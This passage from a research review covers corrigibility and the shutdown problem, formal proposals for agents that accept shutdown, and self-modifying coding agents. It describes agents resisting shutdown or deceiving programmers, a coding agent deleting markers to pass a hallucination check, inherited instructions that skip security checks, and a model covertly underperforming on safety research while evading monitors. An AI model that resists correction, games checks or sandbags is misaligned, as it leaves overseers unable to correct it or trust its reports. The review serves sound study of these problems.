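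Proof-based programs have the same difficulty. In the prisoner's dilemma, they only have to find one outcome that both prefer to mutual defection. Suppose instead that two programs must divide $10 and get nothing unless they agree. One makes a deal only if it can prove that the other will accept an equal split, while the other requires proof that the first will accept $4. Each would reach agreement with an otherwise identical program that accepted the remaining share, but together they get nothing. Their programmers would have to agree on a split before writing the code, because the programs cannot learn which split to choose by reading each other's code.

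Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but do not solve them. They expect randomised strategies to bring further complications. Larger groups also raise the question of who will cooperate with whom. If three programs must divide a prize by majority vote, any two can agree to leave out the third, and a proof that some pair could cooperate does not determine which pair will.

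## Agents that accept shutdown and correction

Programmers who find that they have given an agent the wrong goal will want to change the goal or switch the agent off. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function has reason to stop them. Suppose a diamond maximizer expects to make 1,000 tonnes of diamond if nobody interferes, and 10 tonnes if its programmers give it a new goal. It judges the change by its present goal, so it has reason to use any method of preventing the change that would reduce its output by less than 990 tonnes. Telling the agent that its programmers never wanted diamonds makes no difference, because its utility function depends only on the amount of diamond. Researchers working on tiling try to guarantee that an agent keeps its goal when it modifies itself, but this is desirable only if the goal is right.

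More computing power strengthens an agent's incentive to resist shutdown and correction. A weak agent may find no way to resist that serves its goals better than complying. A stronger agent can compare more plans and is more likely to find one that does, such as pretending to share its programmers' aims until they can no longer correct it.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They reject penalising deception and resistance as a remedy, because the agent would still gain by misleading its programmers and would search for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

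### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues concentrate on the crudest correction, a button that turns the agent off. They want a utility function that gives an agent reason to

1. shut down if someone presses the button,
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it,
3. not press it or cause anyone else to press it,
4. build successors only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

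Nobody knows how to write such a function. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through putting up a building, since stopping its machinery at once might endanger people nearby. The agent must also find the button in its own model of the world, which is a case of ontology identification.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If the agent expects 10 points from carrying on and shutting down earns it 4, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down earns it 20, it will try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 works only until the number of points the agent expects from carrying on changes.

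### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could still seize the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considers making it indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues study a version in which the agent takes an action a, the programmers press the button or do not, and the agent then acts again. Let Uₙ be the normal goal and Uₛ a goal that rewards shutting down. The agent maximises

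Uₙ if nobody presses the button, and

Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E(Uₙ | unpressed, a) − E(Uₛ | pressed, a).

Suppose the agent expects 10 points if the button stays unpressed and 4 if someone presses it, and puts the probability of a press at 30 per cent. Without f, leaving the button working is worth 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 4 = 8.2 points, so the agent would give up 1 point to disable the button and be sure of 9. With f, the agent gets a bonus of 10 − 4 = 6 points after a press, so it expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. Disabling the button still yields 9, so the agent leaves it alone. Because the bonus does not depend on the second action, shutting down is still the agent's best choice after a press.

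However, the agent now values each action a at exactly E(Uₙ | unpressed, a), as if nobody would ever press the button. Soares and colleagues show that this has bad consequences.

The agent will not give up any utility to keep the button working or to build it into successors. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery. With support for the button, the agent expects a utility of 10 if the button is not pressed and 4 if it is. The bonus for a press is then 6, so the total is 10 either way. Leaving out that support saves a little effort, so the agent expects 10.1 without a press, but −90 with one because the machinery would not stop. The bonus rises to 100.1, and the total is 10.1 either way. The agent therefore leaves the button out, however bad the outcome after a press would be. This happens because the bonus formula subtracts Uₛ, so any loss after a press increases the bonus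 by the same amount. The LessWrong article *Utility indifference* criticises a close variant, citing the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E(Uₙ | unpressed, a) is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach the button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button.

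This resembles evidential decision theory, and Soares and colleagues think a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. An agent that asked what would happen if the button failed to go down would value the arm at no more than 5. They consider the successor problem harder, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. An agent that pursued its normal goal exactly would take the extra 0.1, so its designers must decide how much it should sacrifice for the button. If they set no limit, the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Armstrong's own version avoids the successor failure, but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

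*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) adds a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, and proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes". *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) points out that Holtman's approach has trouble with worlds that include the agent itself, so the approach leaves out much of what makes self-modification difficult.

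### When an agent must care about the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether the difficulty was peculiar to utility functions. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about a broader class of agents. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. The theorem assumes that

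- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on which others are available;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z;
- it prefers a better chance of getting what it prefers;
- it does not mind shifts of probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent;
- it thinks at least one step ahead; and
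- it cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

Under these conditions, an agent is safe only if it has no preference between what it expects with the button pressed and with it unpressed. If it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to cause one.

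The second theorem shows how rare that is. It keeps the first two conditions and adds completeness. If an agent with complete preferences doesn't prefer either of two options, it is exactly indifferent, so the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that prefers to discover more facts. Its life may be short or long, and it may discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30.

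Tampering takes time and energy, which might deter an agent. The third theorem shows that patience weakens this deterrent. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and does not care whether it shuts down at step 2 or spends that step discovering nothing. It would then give up all 50 facts at step 1 to avoid shutdown and discover 101 at step 2. Training an agent to be impatient would reduce the problem, but also make the agent less useful.

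Training an agent to dislike tampering would violate the last condition of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether the agent had learned an aversion to tampering in general or only to the methods its trainers had thought of.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, or might simply care about respecting the request. Thorstad concludes that the theorem shows catastrophes would be hard to stop only if one also assumes that the agent is badly confused about people's wishes or largely indifferent to them.

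That is a fair limit on what the theorem proves, but the shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers got the goal wrong. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Such an agent would change its plans on request only if its goal gave the request the right weight.

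### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness. A person might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the utility of pistachio would have to equal the utilities of both mint options, which differ.

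Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Average |
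|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting produces an average of 1.8 paperclips, compared with 1.2 for allowing it. But for either length of life, allowing shutdown produces one more paperclip than resisting. Resisting has the higher average only because it makes the longer life more likely. A POST agent does not value that, so it allows shutdown.

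Thornley proves that this holds whenever resisting requires the agent to give something up, given some further conditions. The main one is that the agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them, just as someone who likes five flavours equally would not pay a shop to change their chances of getting each one. The agent must also think every length of life is possible whatever it does. Thornley expects this of any competent agent, because an agent that updates its beliefs on evidence can never raise a probability from zero.

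The proof does not cover resistance that takes no extra effort. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button just because the site was convenient. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. Surviving after resisting might also be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at step 2. Resisting would then lead to a better outcome if the agent has a long life and a worse one if it has a short life, and the theorem would not determine whether the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly resisting would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting.

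Thornley argues but has not proved that a POST agent's successors would also accept shutdown. The easiest way for a POST agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would have the same preferences. To build a different kind of agent, it would probably have to train one, and would then face its own alignment problem.

Ignoring the probability of each length also has drawbacks. Thorstad describes agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to get more time. A POST agent chooses the short and the long game equally often, however many coins the extra time would bring. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, so it is not fully corrigible.

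### Would the gaps close?

Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences end up with results worse by their own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B, then B for A−. An agent that foresaw such losses might fill the gaps in its preferences, and could then come to care about the shutdown button.

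Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to show that such an agent can avoid choosing badly by making a plan that never ends in A− and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, because the agent's later choice depends on what it gave up earlier. Thornley answers that designers only need this behavior to be possible.

But an agent that follows this plan always picks B over A− after giving up A, so it acts as if it had filled that gap. Petersen calls this trammelling. The discussion under *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a LessWrong post, describes one way this could go wrong, in which an agent keeps the overall probability of a press the same but blocks the button when people want to press it and presses it when they do not.

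Thornley replied there that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse a preference the agent already has. In the paperclip example, the agent already prefers allowing shutdown. For trammelling to lead it to resist, it would first have to choose between a life certain to end after step 1 and one certain to end after step 2. It would later have to give positive probability to lives it had ruled out, which an agent that updates on evidence never does. This is a good answer where resisting has some disadvantage for the agent, but it is weak where resisting has none. Another participant was "reasonably optimistic", but doubted that choosing a suitable decision rule was enough to keep the gaps in the agent's behaviour.

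### Formal proposals since 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) first considers worlds where shutdown gives zero reward from then on, some disasters give a small positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. It proves that no single reward function satisfies all five requirements in every such world. An agent that maximizes total reward stays on whenever it expects more than zero reward from doing so, and it has a strong incentive to rewire its reward.

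Nayebi therefore scores the agent separately on deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, then adds the scores with weights that put safety first. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in that order, and task scores range from −1 to 1. Acting without approval lowers the weighted deference score by 14 points. The agent could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task, a total of 13, so it waits for approval, provided that waiting leaves the switch unaffected. The weighted total is still a single reward, so the proposal depends on choosing better things to measure and on preventing the agent from rewriting them.

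A second theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to imperfectly learned scores, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the discount factor, the value now of one point at the next step. Every safety margin must exceed

2 · (sum of the weights) · γ / (1 − γ).

The margin for low impact is smaller than the weight on the low-impact score. Three other weights are larger than that one, so the sum of the weights is more than four times the low-impact weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ / (1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below one ninth. Larger weights do not help, because both sides of the condition grow together. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about the future. Its upper limit on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added step.

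Nayebi's theorem covers successors by definition, since the action that creates a new agent copies the five scores into it. It does not cover an agent whose scores someone has altered. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program halts, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. A checker can work efficiently if it examines only a limited number of steps.

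Hudson takes a different approach, which turns almost any goal into a corrigible one. The agent first gets the power to refuse any correction at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. It then receives a reward, before each action takes effect, equal to

(the action's value under the original goal if the agent refused corrections) + δ if it accepts them,

where δ is a small bonus. It maximises only this immediate reward. Suppose an agent can go straight to a target, worth 10 if it refuses corrections, or first disable a shutdown signal, worth 9. With δ = 0.1, the four options are worth:

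| | Refuse corrections | Accept corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 10 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal first | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts corrections. Hudson proves that, for goals that do not include their own survival as an end in itself, the new goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first correction arrives. If the agent could block corrections without using any time or resources, it would still be indifferent between blocking and allowing them. The reward also relies on accurate predictions of what would happen if the agent refused a correction. Because the agent learns not to refuse, the problem of evaluating untaken actions returns.

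The main theorem does not cover successors. Hudson describes an extension that passes corrigibility on to new agents, and argues that giving the reward before the action takes effect removes the incentive for deliberate self-modification.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) abandons the third requirement and makes shutdown the AI's goal. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes and can reach its off-button by breaking out of the inner one. This is meant to let it switch itself off before it can do anything dangerous. A sketch of a theorem assumes that the AI's abilities never skip the stage where it can escape the inner sandbox but is not yet dangerous, that it presses the button as soon as it can, and that people do not carry on regardless after a shutdown. The proposal counts creating further AIs as a dangerous ability, so it gives no rule for successors and relies on the AI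 shutting down before it can build any.

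## Whether these problems matter for AI systems built by training

The agents in the preceding theorems have a utility function, a logical theory or a list of hypotheses that somebody wrote down. Companies build today's AI systems by starting with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly changing those numbers to raise its scores. Nobody writes down the resulting system's goal. Researchers have disagreed for over a decade about whether theorems about agents specified by hand apply to trained ones. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call MIRI's approach one of the most controversial in AI safety.

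### Resource limits

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's 2015 post for MIRI, compared machine learning with computer graphics. Graphics programmers choose between approximations by trying them out, and the trade-offs are too complicated for anyone to prove that one method is best. Cannell thought that assuming unlimited computing power could make a problem harder to think about. Someone trying to simulate an infinite universe, for example, may look for a way to compute all of it, whereas a video game computes only what the player can see. Similarly, he argued, an agent with unlimited computing power would extrapolate its model far into the future, so its designers would have to define a utility function over something impossibly complicated. Children instead start with a small model of the world and a few wants, and extend both together.

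Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can choose not to use it. Another commenter answered that assuming unlimited computing power can still lead researchers to ask the wrong question, as in ontology identification. AIXI has enough computing power to replace a rough model of the world with an exact one, so theorists ask what happens to a goal about carbon when carbon atoms are missing from the exact model. A limited agent has no single true model and switches between rough and detailed ones, depending on how much precision is useful. Its designers need the concept of carbon in the rough model to stay linked to the right things in the detailed one. The commenter expected that anyone building a capable AI would have to solve that problem anyway.

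Soares argued mainly from history. The builders of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from databases of hand-written rules, could have concluded that messy problems allow only messy solutions. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later worked out a general way to represent causes and probabilities, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Cannell replied that it had replaced them in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Hand-written systems survived in robotics, computer vision and speech recognition until neural networks began to displace them.

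Soares also asked whether a programmer from the future would explain the algorithm an advanced AI uses to model the world, or say that the AI was a big neural network they had trained for a long time. So far the second answer is much closer to the truth, which means Cannell was right about how capable AI would be built. But Soares also claimed that people need the missing ideas to be confident that such a system is safe, and the success of training doesn't settle that claim.

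A better test is to assume limited computing power again and see which problems disappear. The problems of self-reference mostly remain. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and a Solomonoff inductor with a time limit still cannot consider a world that contains it. These problems arise because an agent is reasoning about something as powerful as itself, regardless of how powerful the agent is. Ontology identification does change form, as the commenter said, and the objection is stronger in that case.

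### What a proof about the world is worth

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objects to the reliance on proof. Any proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about which environments are likely and how far the agent can trust its own memory. Hibbard calls these assumptions arbitrary and concludes that, outside pure mathematics, "logical certainty is an illusion". An agent that proves its action will achieve its goal is no safer than one that calculates a high probability from the same assumptions, and finding the proof takes much longer. Hibbard recommends estimating and then reducing the probability that an AI will depart from its design.

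Yudkowsky had answered a similar point in an October 2013 discussion with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, which is transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He said that he trusted statistical guarantees, but only for exactly what they cover. If someone draws 1,000 items from a well-mixed barrel and all of them work, the next one will very probably work too. He argued that this reasoning does not extend to an AI that rewrites its own code, because any rewrite could permanently change its purpose, and a superintelligent system would operate under conditions that no earlier test had included. As an example of such a change in conditions, he said that evolution tested human brains in an environment without high-fructose corn syrup, which they now have to cope with.

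Steinhardt replied that people "don't go that haywire" in new surroundings, and that no single part of the brain makes decisions alone. When Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers combine proofs, tests and spare hardware, Steinhardt objected that such methods work in space because so little can go wrong there. Yudkowsky said he would happily accept a statistical guarantee of 99.999 per cent, but doubted that testing could provide even 90 per cent.

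Hibbard is right that a proof about the world is only as reliable as its assumptions. But an estimated probability of failure depends on the same assumptions, so this is no reason to prefer an estimate when a proof is available. Some useful proofs also need very few assumptions about the world. An agent can prove that a new sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one without any beliefs about which environment it is in, though it has to trust its hardware.

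Hibbard also argues that agents in our universe can reason about their successors without meeting the Löbian obstacle, because the universe is finite. The theorems of Gödel and Löb apply to theories about infinitely many numbers, and Hibbard estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10^124 bits over the next trillion years. If a theory describes only finitely many things, a program can settle every statement by checking cases, so the theory is consistent and complete. For example, in arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where counting wraps round so that 2 + 1 = 0, the statement "for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0" is true because 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 all equal 0.

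But Hibbard also points out that a finite theory cannot express its own consistency, because it can describe only some of the possible proofs. A parent with such a theory could not state line 3 for all of its successor's proofs either. It would have to check the successor's behaviour case by case, which it can do only for a successor weaker than itself. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would lack the resources to check every case and would have to search for proofs, some of which it would never find.

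### Whether there is a theory to find

In September 2018, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset he distrusted. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, people with this mindset think intelligence is more like momentum than fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for both a planet and a tennis ball. Fitness is also a useful idea in biology, but it depends on an organism's surroundings, and no short formula covers both bacteria and whales. If intelligence is like fitness, an exact theory of the ideal agent may explain little about any agent that people actually build.

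Ngo has since come to largely accept the view that the phrase was meant to criticise. The research so far gives some support to each position, though his change of mind is not itself evidence. Logical induction turned a vague question about reasonable mathematical beliefs into one condition, that no efficient trader can exploit the prices, and many separate results followed from it. The concept of momentum became useful in the same way. But nobody has found a comparable condition for logical counterfactuals, and the main proposals still give different answers in simple cases.

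Much of the research would still apply to trained systems even if Ngo's original doubt were correct. The proof that no machine can predict every program that consults it makes no assumptions about rationality. Moser and colleagues' theorem about gates that approve an AI's changes to itself makes none either. Such results therefore apply to any program, including a trained network. The positive results are less certain to apply, because they describe agents that meet exact conditions, which a trained network may not meet even roughly.

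### The distance to real designs

Karnofsky began the 2013 conversation by asking whether MIRI's problems were likely to be useful to anyone, either as part of MIRI's own attempt to build a Friendly AI or as published research for others. Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the start, and thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. Amodei asked about a vision system that a company like Google might train without any thought for safety, and could not see why an AI containing such a system would necessarily be dangerous, especially if the AI understood the system's limitations. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, still doubted in 2017 that work on idealised agents would be used in real designs.

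Yudkowsky agreed with Amodei about the vision system, saying that a component that only forms beliefs could go into a Friendly AI even if it came from statistical learning. He worried about systems that produce behaviour directly, by changing their policies at random, running them in simulation and keeping whichever worked best. If such policies also controlled how the system modified itself, he thought making the system safe might take another 50 years of research. He had never expected to hand finished results to an unrelated AI project. The project would have to be designed around safety "from the ground up".

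No leading company has built its AI that way, so by Yudkowsky's own account the most direct way of using the research has not come about. The research might still help people recognise a problem in systems of another design. Modern training comes close to what worried him, because reinforcement learning tries out behaviour and strengthens whatever scores well. Since 2025, some of the resulting systems have also been rewriting their own code.

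### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their machine is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the program around it, including its tools and its way of working. Each round has four steps:

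1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own test results, suggest a new feature, and write the feature into its code to produce a child.
3. Test the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

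After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, for example, and had learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The gains also held with a newer language model, with which the first agent scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5. Progress soon slowed when the first agent, rather than its descendants, wrote all the changes.

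Zhang and colleagues state their key assumption openly: an agent that does better on coding tests is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested it. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors. They measured how well the score that each method uses to choose parents matches the later success of an agent's line, meaning the best result among its descendants. They compared the Darwin machine with their own and with an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench:

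| Method | Correlation with later success | Best agent's score | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 50.0% | stopped by repeated errors |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 56.7% | 517 |

A correlation of 0.285 means that an agent's own score accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how well its descendants do. The Huxley machine therefore scores an agent by the share of tests passed by the agent and its descendants, pooled together. Suppose agent A passes 25 tests out of 50 and its descendants pass 40 out of 100, while agent B passes 20 out of 50 and its descendants pass 60 out of 100. A scores higher on its own, but B and its descendants pass 80 tests out of 150, compared with 65 for A and its descendants, so the selection rule favours building on B.

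All three methods started from an agent that scored 40 per cent, and their best agents differed little. The Huxley machine's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks, and the Darwin machine's solved 32. A longer run on all 500 tasks is better evidence that the method works. It raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent, which is 41 more tasks solved.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a machine that knew the true long-term value of every agent's family could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that proofs use no resources, that every modification uses the same amount, and that tests can be repeated under the same conditions. The last assumption removes much of the danger of self-modification. Schmidhuber's original machine had one life, and a bad rewrite could end it, but with repeatable tests, an agent that wrecks itself scores badly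 and the search continues with another.

### What a test shows about later changes

Both machines avoid the Löbian obstacle because they never try to prove that their successors reason soundly. They still have to judge an agent without seeing the changes it will make later, which is the problem behind the Vingean principle, and a test gives limited information about those changes. The Huxley machine's family score helps only once an agent has descendants. Until then, the score is just the agent's own test result, which predicts poorly.

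A test can also reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues asked their machine to cure a fault in which the language model falsely claimed to have used a tool and made up the output. They detected the fault by inserting special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, then checking whether the model imitated the markers in its text. Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers, against instructions, so that the check found nothing. The fault remained. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when the code was visible. Agent 96, which had tried to cure the fault itself, scored lower. This is the webcam problem from the diamond maximizer in a working system, although here people noticed it by reading the code.

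*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence as of October 2026. Showing that one change helped does not show that the benefit lasts through later versions, and even a lasting benefit does not show that the system has become better at making changes. The survey cites a review of 26 studies that claimed to have improved the improvement procedure. Only four of them compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget.

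The Darwin machine cannot alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Newer systems remove some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a task, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the Hyperagents system can edit the procedure that produces its modifications. Pu and colleagues warn that any guarantee about the old procedure must then be rechecked for the new one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents faced the same difficulty with proofs. The survey cites their work among formal results that hold only under stated assumptions, and calls it an open question how safety requirements survive repeated revisions in systems built on language models.

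In one experiment in the survey, a fault outlasted the tests that caused it. Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents programming tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. The system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tests. In another study, agents kept scoring well on tests they had written themselves, while their performance on protected tests got worse.

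Better testing helps. Pu and colleagues describe a method that builds small sets of tests to catch changes in behaviour. These caught 59.9 per cent of such changes, compared with 25.3 per cent for the software's existing tests, and wrongly rejected 4 per cent of harmless ones. Another method lets a system reuse the same test set many times by telling it only whether each change was accepted. It guarantees that accepted changes are real improvements on tasks of the kind the set was drawn from. Yudkowsky would presumably accept that guarantee, since it covers the case his barrel illustrates. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* sets a broader requirement, that an agent should behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

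### Delegating the research to AI

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought people could not safely delegate to AI, though an AI that can improve software and prove theorems might be able to solve them. According to the 2015 post for MIRI, machines will eventually take over many technical problems, but it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning.

AI is now very good at proving theorems that somebody has stated. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If Lean has checked a proof, people can use the result without trusting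 the model.

Some problems in this field could be approached the same way. Wyeth and Hutter left open whether their corrected predictor works in environments that involve chance, and Catt and colleagues left a conjecture about Self-AIXI unproven. A model could work on either problem today, and a proof checker could catch mistakes in its proofs.

Most of the field's central problems do not yet have a statement to prove. Soares and Fallenstein described the task in naturalized induction as finding a problem statement, and a theory of logical counterfactuals would first have to say what makes a counterfactual correct. A proof checker cannot help with either task. If a researcher had formalised the early draft of Arbital's diamond maximizer, which asked for bonds to three other carbon atoms, Lean would have accepted any valid theorem about it, even though the theorem would have described graphite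 rather than diamond. Demski ran into the same problem in the recent mathematics on trust.

A model that works badly on purpose would make this harder. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when presented as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The behaviour grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitors mostly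 missed it. The company did not find the exact cause.

These were coding tasks, some of which a well-meaning assistant might reasonably dislike. Nothing suggests that the model would object to decision theory. Still, Soares's argument was about reasoners that make mistakes, whereas this model could do the work but held back. If a model held back on a stated theorem, the only result would be a missing proof. If it held back while looking for a definition, it might offer one that was plausible but slightly wrong, and users would notice the error only if they understood the subject well enough. People can therefore safely delegate more of this research than the agenda allowed in 2014, but not the search for definitions, where the agenda's argument was always most convincing.

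### Who does the work now

The field has always been small. When Soares wrote in 2015, MIRI's research team had three people. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its agent foundations team left later that year.

The research has continued elsewhere. Demski and Eisenstat, both formerly of MIRI, are developing the theories of trust and condensation. Hutter and Wyeth lead the work on embedded versions of AIXI, Wentworth and Lorell study natural latents, and philosophers such as Thornley and Thorstad have taken up the shutdown problem. These groups still work on many of the old questions but no longer share an agenda. Several have moved closer to trained systems. Thornley's proposal is a training method, and Demski's current model is about when people should trust an AI's conclusions, which anyone who delegates this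 research to an AI will need to know.
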